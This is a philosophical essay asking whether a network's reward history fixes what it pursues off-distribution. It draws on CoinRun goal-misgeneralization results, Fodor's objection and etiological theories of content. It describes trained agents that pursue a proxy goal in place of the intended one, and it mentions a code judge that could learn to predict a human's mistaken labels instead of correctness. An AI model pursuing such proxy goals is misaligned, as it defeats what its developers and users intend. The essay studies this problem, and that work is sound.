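# Whether a network's training history tells us what it will pursue outside its training distribution

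## Desire, selection history and training by reward

Etiological theories of content, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, hold that what a mental state represents or aims at depends on the history that selected or reinforced it. For example, a desire counts as a desire for water because of what states of that kind did in the past. Philosophers developed the idea for animals and people, but artificial neural networks also have such a history, since training shapes them by feedback. We might therefore hope to learn from that history what a trained network is after.

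CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, with the coin at the far right of each level and a reward only for collecting it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels like these and then moved the coin. The network mostly ran past the coin to the right-hand end, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated. Every reward in training had come for touching a coin at the right-hand end of a level. If a desire is for whatever its history reinforced, then whether the network came to want the coin or the right-hand end depends on which of them its history favours, and it is not obvious that it favours either.

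### Functions that come from history

Etiological theories take their central notion, function, from biology. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors may listen for the noise, but it is a side effect, while pumping is the heart's function. An etiological account explains this difference by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because their pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed, and the noise did not contribute to this.

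Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical version in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out his formula: X has the function Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. This turned out to be too broad. Suppose a man grips a pole, the grip lets current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts the current, so under the formula, the grip's function is to conduct electricity. Later writers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, therefore also require that X be there because of a process of selection.

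A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. This gap between what a thing is for and what it does is what attracts philosophers of mind, who need to account for false beliefs and unmet desires. A thing also doesn't have to perform its function often. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that the function of sperm is fertilization, even though nearly all sperm die before they fertilize anything.

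A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but nobody thinks flippers are for flying. Some etiological theorists therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. The same question of how far back to look arises for a network that learns one task and then a different one.

### From function to desire

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world match it. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) illustrates this with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can serve as an inventory of what someone has bought or as a shopping list. If the list and the contents of the bag don't match, the error is in the list when it is an inventory, but in the contents of the bag when it is a shopping list.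 An account of what a desire is *for* therefore has to identify the state of affairs that the desire has the function of bringing about.

Millikan explains the function of desires by their selection history. On her account, desires are directive representations, whose function is to guide the mechanisms that use them to bring about what is desired. They have this function because, often enough in the past, such guidance explained why the systems that make and use desires survived and spread. She grants that most desires may never be fulfilled. A desire that no ancestor had, such as wanting to climb Mount Everest backward, can inherit a function from the mechanism that formed it. Her comparison is with a chameleon's skin, which contains a mechanism that rearranges pigment to match the surroundings. Each colouring it produces has the function of hiding the animal, because that is the mechanism's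 function.

In a 1993 formulation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau says that a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. Some past selection mechanism favoured the ability to form that desire because the desire had that effect. One objection is that every desire would then be a desire for survival and offspring, since natural selection ultimately rewards those. Papineau replies by appealing to specific functions. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce when we analyse the whole system into its components. The heart's specific function is to pump, and it has performed that function even if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Likewise, the desire for water has performed its function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach makes the water useless.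 In a trained network, reward takes the place of survival, and the network's desire could be for something more immediate that led to reward. Critics doubt that the method always picks out the right effect (people may want sex and not babies), and the same doubt applies to networks.

Fred Dretske explains belief and desire through the individual's own learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and learning connects that visual state to pecking. The state now controls the behaviour because it occurred when red pellets were present, and for Dretske this makes it a representation of them, as a belief requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports his view that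 desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning. The bird's desire would then be for whatever reinforced the pecking.

Timothy Schroeder developed this into a complete theory of desire, which Dretske had not done. On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. This implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, provided it could represent and learn, which many people find hard to accept. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that even if Dretske can account for single pieces of behaviour, he has trouble with long sequences whose steps make sense only as contributions to a goal.

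A network has no biological ancestors, so Dretske's version, which appeals to reinforcement within one lifetime, is the easiest to apply. Papineau's and Millikan's versions could also apply, since Papineau's early work allows for selection by learning and Millikan lets functions arise from the selection of cultural items.

### How training by reward works

A neural network contains a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the input is the current state of some environment (for CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) and the output is an action. The network's mapping from states to actions is its *policy*. After each action, the training program returns a number called the *reward*. Langosco and colleagues gave 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. A learning algorithm then makes a *parameter update*, changing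 the weights slightly so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A network's *training history* is the full sequence of data, rewards and updates that produced it.

Most useful actions earn nothing at the time. A jump over a pit halfway through a level brings no reward, so the algorithm needs a way of giving it credit. Butlin explains one such method, Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much total reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step the algorithm shifts the estimate in the direction of

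R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Take γ = 0.9, let all estimates start at zero, and let each update move an estimate halfway towards the value of the expression. The last step onto the coin brings a reward of 10 and ends the level, so the estimate for that step rises to 5. The next time the agent makes the jump before that step, the immediate reward is 0, but the expression equals 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for the jump rises to 2.25. After enough runs, the estimates for actions near the start rise too. The CoinRun agents learned by a different algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, which adjusts the policy itself, but it also credits early actions for later reward.

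The *training distribution* is the range of situations a network meets in training and how often it meets each one. A network is *off-distribution* when it meets a kind of situation that training did not include. *Co-rewarded features* are features that were present together whenever reward came, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. A level with the coin in the middle separates them. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent stays competent off-distribution but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. They call the reward it was trained on the intended objective and the one it appears to pursue the behavioural objective. Because this definition concerns only behaviour, an agent can meet it whether or not any of its inner states is a desire.

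### Whether gradient training is selection

Natural selection changes a population as variants arise and some leave more offspring than others. In gradient training, an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter of a single network would reduce the error or raise the expected reward, then adjusts all the parameters at once. This process involves no competition between networks and no reproduction. If etiological functions require selection, a network trained this way may not be able to have any.

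Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think it can. They treat the training of language models as artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist. They regard it as a crucial disanalogy that mutations are random while weight changes go in the direction of lower error, but they reply that this makes no difference to the theory, because both processes provide a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They seem right on this narrow point, since the heart example depended on why hearts persisted, not on how the first ones arose.

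The lack of a population is a harder problem. Millikan defines a proper function, roughly, as what a type of thing has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction, and a disposition inside one network does not reproduce. Justin Garson has proposed a looser notion of selection, which requires only that some items be kept and others discarded, whether or not any are copied. He had neural selection in mind, but network weights seem to qualify too. One could also follow Millikan's chameleon example and say that the network's states inherit functions from the training algorithm, which engineers built for a purpose. But that would settle rather easily that the CoinRun agent wants the coin, since the coin was the goal the engineers intended. The approach would also make the network's desire depend on other people's intentions, when the theory was supposed to explain how a state can be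 about something without relying on another mind.

Butlin follows Nicholas Shea in treating natural selection and learning from feedback as separate ways for a feature to become stable because of its effects, rather than treating learning as a form of natural selection. In both cases, Butlin argues, an entity has features that can persist or change, it receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect that environment, and feedback determines which features persist. The entity is a population in evolution and a single system in learning. Butlin acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, but this seems the better way to put the matter, because the word "selection" matters less than the explanation it stands for. If a network jumps at pits because jumping at pits led to reward, then it has that disposition because of what the disposition did. This will not hold for every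 part of a network. A parameter that made no difference to reward is not shaped by it and may stay close to its random starting value, so it would be a mistake to look for its function.

Butlin argues that a network's internal states can have functions without the network having goals. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned from pictures with correct labels. The pattern of activity that panda pictures produce in it has the function of bringing about the label "panda", because training preserved the weights that made that connection. But AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback concerns one answer at a time, so it could never learn to do one thing for the sake of something later. AlexNet would count as an agent under Dretske's conditions, which Butlin takes as a sign that they are too weak. He adds the requirement that the learning process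 be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how present outputs make later reward possible. Reinforcement learning meets this requirement. One can then explain the system's behaviour by its contribution to reward over a whole episode, and such an explanation attributes a goal to the system as a whole. It also partly answers the complaint about extended sequences of behaviour.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) denies that a language model has goals while it is only learning to predict the next word of existing text, because its outputs do not affect its later inputs. Later training by reinforcement can change that. Butlin makes a stronger claim about systems that search ahead with a model of their environment, which is that they may act for reasons.

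Butlin's argument does not establish what the goal is directed at. The CoinRun agent's actions became stable because they contributed to greater cumulative reward, and the agent received that reward for getting the coin, which was at the right-hand end. Butlin also distinguishes having a goal in his sense from having a goal in mind.

### Content and prediction

The standard thought experiment against etiological theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect physical replica of a person formed by chance. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains, its inner states have the same causal organization as ours but none of our history. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Shea allows that its states can gain content once it starts to learn from feedback.

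Butlin considers a system trained by supervised learning to copy what a reinforcement-learning agent does in each situation. If the copy is perfect, the two behave identically, but on his account only the agent has goals. The content that an etiological theory assigns to a state, its *etiological content*, can therefore differ between networks that would behave identically.

The CoinRun case combines two separate questions. The first is what makes a state in the network a desire for the coin. The second is how an observer could predict, before the coin moves, where the network will go. An etiological theory could answer the first question and be of no use for the second. For example, it might attribute a desire for the coin to a network that runs past every coin, and treat the running past as a malfunction, like the failure of a damaged heart. Once training has stopped, the network's behaviour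 depends on its current parameters and its inputs, and its training history affects behaviour only through those parameters. But engineers often know much more about the rewards a network received than they can read from its weights, so the training history might be valuable evidence about behaviour even if it did nothing to determine what the network desires.

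## The objection: rewarded features that always occurred together

The problem of co-rewarded features predates neural networks. Philosophers usually illustrate it with a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving within reach. Where frogs evolved, such things were mostly flies, so snapping kept frogs fed, and natural selection preserved the visual state that triggers the snap. An etiological theorist is supposed to be able to identify what the state represents from this history, but the history fits "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" equally well.

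Jerry Fodor once devised a theory of this kind, then gave it up and became one of its fiercest critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 1990 argument. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies were small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. If snapping at flies was adaptive, snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally adaptive, because both descriptions applied on the same occasions. Fodor calls natural selection *extensional*, meaning that what is adaptive under one description is adaptive under any other that picks out the same things.

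The choice of description determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose an experimenter rolls a dark bead past the frog and the frog snaps at it. If the visual state represents flies, the frog has made an error. If it represents small, dark, moving things, the frog was right, even though the bead isn't food. If we simply picked one description, the content of the frog's state would depend on our choice and not on the frog's history. Philosophers call this *indeterminacy*, the lack of a fact about which of several candidate contents a state has. Unlike ignorance, it can't be resolved with more evidence.

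Fodor applied the same reasoning to what an animal is trying to get. In *Fodor Against Darwinism*, he considers the proposal that a frog's intention to catch a fly is about flies because selection favoured the behaviour for catching and eating flies. If selection cannot distinguish flies from small, dark, moving things, the proposal fails for intentions too, and likewise for desires. According to *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, he held that much the same is true of learning. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises his objection when it considers how theories like Millikan's might apply to AI systems.

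### The premises

For a trained network, the objection has four premises:

1. What a network's goal-directing state is a desire for depends only on what training reinforced.
2. In training, certain features were present together whenever reward came, and absent together whenever it did not.
3. If two features always occurred together in this way, training reinforced the pursuit of one exactly as much as the pursuit of the other.
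4. Outside training, there are situations in which pursuing one feature calls for different behaviour from pursuing the other.

The training history therefore does not settle which feature the network desires, so nobody can use a desire inferred from that history to predict what the network will do when the features no longer occur together.

The claim that content depends only on what training reinforced is the etiological theory applied to networks. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Nicholas Shea's version of the theory to language models. On Shea's view, an outcome of behaviour is a success if outcomes of that kind helped, in the system's history, to create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way. The difficulty is that an outcome can be of more than one kind. Every successful CoinRun run ended with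 the agent both touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Goldstein and Levinstein face the same difficulty when they say that a weight configuration gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, the measure of error on the training data. Two configurations that give the same outputs on all the training data have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that training reinforces both features equally. In a critique of a book by Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Elliott Sober states their general version of this premise as the claim that when every creature in a population has either both of two traits or neither, selection cannot be for just one of them. That claim looks too strong, because pumping and thumping always went together in hearts, yet hardly anyone doubts that selection favoured hearts for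 the pumping.

For networks, though, there is a better argument for it. Suppose a second training program gives a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end of a level, regardless of where the coin is. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, the two programs return the same reward after every action. If they also start from the same weights and make the same random choices, the learning algorithm will make the same updates. The two finished networks will then be identical, so their weights can't show whether the program rewarded reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. An etiological theorist could still insist that one network desires the coin and the other the right-hand end, much as, on that theory, a person differs in content from a newly formed Swampman. But identical networks do the same thing when someone moves the coin, so this difference in desire could not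 help anyone predict what they will do.

The objection matters in practice because the rewarded features can occur separately. Fodor's later examples include being triangular and being trilateral, which no possible figure could separate. Some philosophers answer that two such properties are really one if they have all the same causal powers, so a theory of reference has nothing to distinguish. No prediction depends on whether they are right. But a coin can easily be placed away from the end of a level, and we then need to predict where the network will go.

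### One equation, two unknowns

Some simple algebra makes the problem exact. Let C be 1 if the agent has reached the coin and 0 if not, and let E be 1 if it has reached the right-hand end and 0 if not. Suppose the agent values an outcome at

V = aC + bE

where a is the weight it gives to the coin and b the weight it gives to the right-hand end. Count the reward of 10 as one unit. In training, reward came only when C and E were both 1, so an agent whose values match the reward must satisfy

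a + b = 1

At all other times C and E were both 0, so the formula gives 0 for any a and b. Training therefore supplies only one equation, a + b = 1, for two unknowns. An agent with a = 1 and b = 0 cares only about the coin, one with a = 0 and b = 1 cares only about the right-hand end, and one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3 cares about both. Even a = 2 and b = −1 fits, although this agent would dislike reaching an end without a coin.

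Suppose the coin is now in the middle of the level, and the run stops when the agent reaches either the coin or the right-hand end, so it can get only one of them. The coin is worth a and the right-hand end is worth b. Leaving distance aside, the agent goes for the coin if a is greater than b and for the end if b is greater than a. Training fixed only the sum of a and b, so it doesn't determine which one the agent chooses.

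Discounting slightly favors whichever goal is nearer. With a discount factor γ, a coin m steps away is worth aγᵐ now, and an end n steps away is worth bγⁿ. Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999. If the coin is 200 steps nearer than the end, the agent prefers it when a is more than about 0.82 times b. This lowers the threshold for a from 0.5 to 0.45, but we still need to know a to predict which goal the agent will prefer.

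The problem grows with the number of features rewarded together. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin also stood next to a wall, and Langosco and colleagues mention a tall, left-facing wall as another possible target for the agent. With a weight c for the wall, the equation becomes a + b + c = 1, which leaves two weights free instead of one.

A real network does not store two such numbers, and its behaviour may not follow from any weighted sum. In this toy model, though, one training level with the coin in the middle would remove the problem. Reaching the coin there earns a reward of 1 while E is 0, so a must be 1, and b must then be 0.

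### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the condition for goals in general. They represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and they consider a set S of distributions available for training. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies on every distribution in S. In the toy model, all the agents with a + b = 1 meet this condition, because in every training level the best thing for any of them to do is reach the right-hand end, where the coin is.

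Ambiguity is harmless if the two goals never lead to very different results, so Friedl and colleagues add a second definition. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, on some distribution, possibly outside training, every policy that is optimal under Ũ scores very badly under U.

Their lemma applies to training strategies that may produce any agent that is optimal by U on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a strategy may produce an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions and so does very badly by U there. This is because an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is also optimal by U throughout training, so it is one of the agents the strategy may produce.

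Their example is an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label in training is right, the system could learn either to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Only cases in which the engineer is wrong would separate the two policies, and in those cases the labels would reward predicting what the engineer would say.

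The lemma shows that training could produce the unwanted agent, but gives no probability that it will. It also assumes that training may produce *any* agent that is optimal on the training distributions. A learning algorithm that always favoured U over Ũ would violate that assumption. Friedl and colleagues have shown that feedback on behaviour does not by itself guarantee the right goal, but they have not ruled out a learning algorithm that happens to favour it.

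### What an observer can recover

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward function by watching what it does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of uncertainty. One is *representational unidentifiability*. An agent that assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four states will behave exactly like one that assigns 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in every environment. Only the units differ, so Amin and Singh think we should ignore this uncertainty. (They put in the same class the fact that any behaviour at all is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere.)

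The other source is *experimental unidentifiability*, where the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid with some walls. From every starting point, it takes a shortest path to a square, x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent goes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls shows that y attracts the agent. Another arrangement shows that the agent chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

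In CoinRun, experiments can test how a compares with b, while whether a + b equals 1 or 10 depends only on the choice of units. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can arise when the situations that distinguish an agent's behavioural objective from the intended one appear only at test time.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment can remove the experimental kind of uncertainty. Such an observer can recover the reward function, apart from its units, to any desired precision, and the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But when they simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes with rewards between 0 and 10, their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

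In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has a particular reward function from the start, but the observer can't see it. Fodor, by contrast, argues that the frog's history leaves no fact to find. An engineer looking at a training record in which the coin never moved could be in either position. The network may already have a definite preference between the coin and the right-hand end, which testing would reveal even though studying the rewards would not. So the objection could show that training history can't be used to predict what the network will pursue, while leaving open whether the network's desire has a definite object.

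### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments, including the one with CoinRun, as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained the CoinRun agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, which varied enough that an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. In the test levels, the coin was in a random, reachable place. Agents that ran past it still handled enemies and obstacles well, and the result was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in one corner gave a similar result.

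An agent with no interest in coins will still run into one now and then, so the experimenters worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so they had some interest in it. In the toy model, this result is consistent with b being well above a, and a being somewhat above 0.

The experimenters also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. They counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent failed in capability if it died or got stuck, and it failed in its goal if it reached the end of the level without the coin. When only 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 in 100,000) had randomly placed coins, goal failures became much less common, and more random placement reduced them further. The network could therefore learn to go for the coin, but it had lacked training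 levels in which going for the coin and going right earned different rewards.

The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that Langosco and colleagues did not test a smaller share. In the three grid worlds that Abdel Sadek's team used, agents given ordinary training learned the intended goal only when levels that distinguish it from the proxy goal made up enough of the training, about 10% in two worlds and about 1% in the third. With smaller shares, the agents did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy goal on the others.

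The objection does not require the rewarded features to occur together every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so an agent that pursues the proxy optimally loses no reward on such a level. If a share α of the training levels do distinguish the two goals, and the reward is scaled so that an agent can lose at most 1 on any level, then an agent that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere loses at most α on average. Real training stops a little short of the optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum and α is no greater than ε, it may stop at an agent that pursues the proxy goal.

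So a training history can contain some evidence in favour of the coin and still produce an agent that heads for the right-hand end. Etiological theorists might find this harder to deal with than perfect co-occurrence. Only the coin brought reward on the rare levels that separated the two features, so a theorist would have good reason to say that training reinforced going for the coin, even though the agent would run past it.

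Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training history, using a program that selects levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to be levels that separate the two goals, so the agent trains on them more often. The method usually worked with a smaller share of such levels in the original supply than ordinary training needed. If the supply contained none, the method could help only when the program could create them by editing other levels.

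### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else, or it may just be bad at the game. Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition of goal misgeneralization to separate these cases. Following earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, they contrast *agents*, which pursue some reward function, with *devices*, which follow a rule from observations to actions without pursuing anything. Let τ be the path that a policy takes through a test environment. They calculate

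p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the first line, p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing reward function R would take path τ, and η_agt(R) is the weight given to R before seeing the path. The sum runs over all reward functions under consideration. The second line is the same calculation for devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the off-distribution test environment and, on average over its paths there, p_agt is greater than p_dev.

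Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One set of paths led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent had produced these. Another set wandered at random unless it crossed a memorized route, and for these the probability was about 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and that useful starting weights for the reward functions are hard to choose. For CoinRun, they counted where the agents went instead.

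Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more strictly. They require an agent to be optimal under the utility function U throughout training, then optimal under a different utility function on the new distributions while doing very badly under U. An agent that sometimes falls into a pit would not meet this definition, although experiments produce agents of this kind.

Neither definition mentions what made the agent pursue its goal, so an observer can apply them without deciding what the agent desires. If two reward functions explain an agent's test behaviour equally well, only the starting weights in Langosco and colleagues' version can favour one over the other. For example, when the agents ran to the end of the level, they might have been moving right or heading for the wall. Only a further test, with a wall they could pass through, showed that they kept moving right.

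### From several candidates to no answer

The objection shows that the rewards are compatible with many goals. This makes a network's desire indeterminate, or its behaviour unpredictable, only if nothing besides the rewards favours any of these goals over the others. The CoinRun results count against that assumption.

The goal of reaching the coin in any of the 100,000 training levels and standing still in all others earns full reward in training. The premise about equal reinforcement therefore makes it as good a candidate as the goal of reaching the coin or the right-hand end. But in levels with displaced coins, the agents ran and jumped competently to the end instead of standing still, so something other than the rewards ruled out this goal.

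Langosco and colleagues accept that a network won't necessarily learn a proxy goal just because one exists, yet their agents favoured the right-hand end over the coin in run after run, with different random seeds. The rewards fitted both goals equally well, so something else must have caused the preference. If the cause was a detail of the training history that a list of co-occurring features leaves out, an etiological theorist can appeal to that detail. If the cause was the network's architecture or learning algorithm, the preference would be more awkward for the theory, because training would not have reinforced the right-hand end any more than the coin. The preference could still help an engineer predict where the network will go.

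## The reply that history is finer than correlation

The objection depends on treating a training history as a list of the features present whenever the agent was rewarded. An etiological theorist can reply that this list leaves out what caused the reward. The coin and the right-hand end of the level were both present each time the CoinRun agent earned its 10 points, but the program awarded them because of the coin.

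This reply relies on the distinction Sober drew in 1984 between selection *of* and selection *for*, which he explained with a child's toy. A closed tube contains balls of several sizes and a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. If a child shakes the tube, only green balls reach the bottom. Sober says there has been selection *of* green balls, because they got through, but selection *for* being small, because their size let them through and their colour had no effect. A small ball painted red would still reach the bottom, and a large green ball would stay at the top.

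The same check works for CoinRun. Touching the coin would still have been rewarded if it had been halfway along a training level, but reaching the right-hand end without the coin there would have brought no reward. So training selected for touching the coin, and the end seems to be like the green colour of the balls. If so, the premise that training reinforces two features equally whenever they occur together is false.

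Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers Fodor's frog example by arguing that selection is a causal process, and that a causal explanation can't swap one property for another just because the two always occur together. Frogs survived because their food was nutritious, not because it was small and black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly accepted this point.

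### Fodor's attack on selection for

Fodor did not accept this reply. In his 2010 book with Piattelli-Palmarini, he attacked the notion of "selection for" itself. The claim that selection was for one of two linked traits depends on what would happen if a creature had only one of them, a case that never occurred. Fodor thought a breeder could make such a claim true by having one of the traits in mind, and so could a law of nature under which creatures with that trait do better than their rivals. But evolution has no breeder, and Fodor thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the creature and its surroundings. If he was right, nothing makes it true that selection favoured hearts for pumping rather than for thumping.

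Sober, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher all replied to the book. Their main answer is that ordinary causation is enough to distinguish a trait that was selected for from one that was merely correlated with it. The heart's pumping helped ancestral animals and its thumping did not, and this difference required no breeder or general law about which hearts win. Similarly, the balls got through Sober's toy because of their size, which can be explained without a mind or a special law of ball-sorting. Another objection is that Fodor's argument would count against every explanation of a trait as an adaptation.

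The argument is even weaker against trained networks, because training has both things Fodor thought evolution lacked. A program assigns reward by an explicit rule, which also covers levels that never came up in training, and somebody wrote that rule with an aim in mind. We can read the code to find out what reward the program would have given for a displaced coin, whereas biologists have to work out what a silent heart would have done.

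### When both features helped

Selection for a property requires only that the property contributed causally, and several properties can do so at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of an antelope gene that alters the shape of haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Selection was for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog got fed *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, so selection was for that response too. For this reason many philosophers, including Artiga in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, deny that Sober's distinction can settle content.

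The same difficulty arises in CoinRun. Reaching an empty end would have earned no reward, but in every successful run the agent got to the coin by moving right, so moving right contributed to the reward just as the frog's response contributed to its meals. Judging by the test with a passable end wall, moving right also seemed to be what the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues were pursuing. Sober's distinction therefore lets us rule out features that did nothing, but it leaves both the coin and moving right as candidates. An etiological theory needs a further condition to choose between them.

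### Four theories applied to CoinRun

Four theories offer such a condition. Most of this work concerns simple perceptual states, and Shea sets beliefs and desires aside, so applying it to goals takes an extra step. We can suppose that some state inside the trained network steers the agent, ask what that state represents according to each theory, and treat the answer as the agent's goal.

Millikan looks at the *consumer* of a representation, the system that uses it. In the frog, the prey-catching system uses the visual state. That system fed the frog only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the presence of food is what Millikan calls a *Normal condition* for the system to do its job. A Normal condition doesn't have to hold often. The visual state therefore represents frog food. In CoinRun, the consumer would be the later part of the network, which turns the steering state into button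 presses. Those presses brought reward only when they took the agent to a coin, so the state represents where the coin is, and an agent that runs past the coin has made an error.

Paul Pietroski invented a case to show what is wrong with such verdicts. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. Those kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents the absence of snorf, although living kimu may never have seen one. Pietroski points out that if somebody planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Moving the coin in CoinRun is the same experiment, since it also separates two things that used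 to occur together.

Millikan accepts the verdict about the kimu. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. But this leaves no rational explanation for the walk to the flag, which is the behavior that corresponds to running past the coin.

Neander looks at the mechanism that *produces* the state. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the mechanism has the function of responding to, and selection can't favour a mechanism for a sensitivity the mechanism never had. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things and cannot detect nutrients, so the state's content is "small, dark, moving thing". On the same reasoning, the kimu represent red. To apply the theory to CoinRun, we would need to know what the network was responding to during training.

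Langosco and colleagues provide some evidence about this. Their agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The experimenters showed the critic images from various stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic typically gave its highest estimate just to the left of the wall. The actor ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the same training history produced a critic that valued being at the wall and an actor that kept going right.

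On Neander's theory, then, the actor's steering state probably represents something like the way to the right, and an agent that runs past a coin is not making an error. (The actor was slightly sensitive to coins, since it touched them more often than chance would predict.) This conclusion fits the behaviour, but we can reach it only by experimenting on the trained network, because the actor and the critic have the same record of rewards.

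Artiga adds a step to Millikan's theory. Dragonflies have neurons that fire when prey comes into view. If the prey are all mosquitoes, several properties explain why chasing them benefited the dragonflies, such as being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious. Artiga proposes that the neurons represent whichever property best explains why the others occur together. On this proposal the neurons represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains why the prey are small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why they are nutritious.

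This method fits CoinRun badly. Being small and being nutritious are properties of one insect, tied together by its biology, while the coin and the end of the level are separate things that a level-building program placed side by side. If only the coin belongs in the explanation of past success, the state represents the coin, because there is no other candidate. If the right-hand end belongs there as well, the state may represent the end instead, because the program put the coin wherever the end was, so the end explains the coin's position better than the reverse. If neither explains the other, Artiga's rule leaves both in the content, and the state represents a coin at the end of a level, which doesn't tell us what the agent will do when it can reach only one of them.

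Shea bases content on *task functions*. Leaving aside deliberate design, an outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and external conditions. The outcome must also have been stabilized by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping an organism to survive. Touching the coin meets both conditions, at least within the training distribution. Reaching the right-hand end is even more robust, because the agent still does it when the coin is elsewhere, but it's less clear that training stabilized it.

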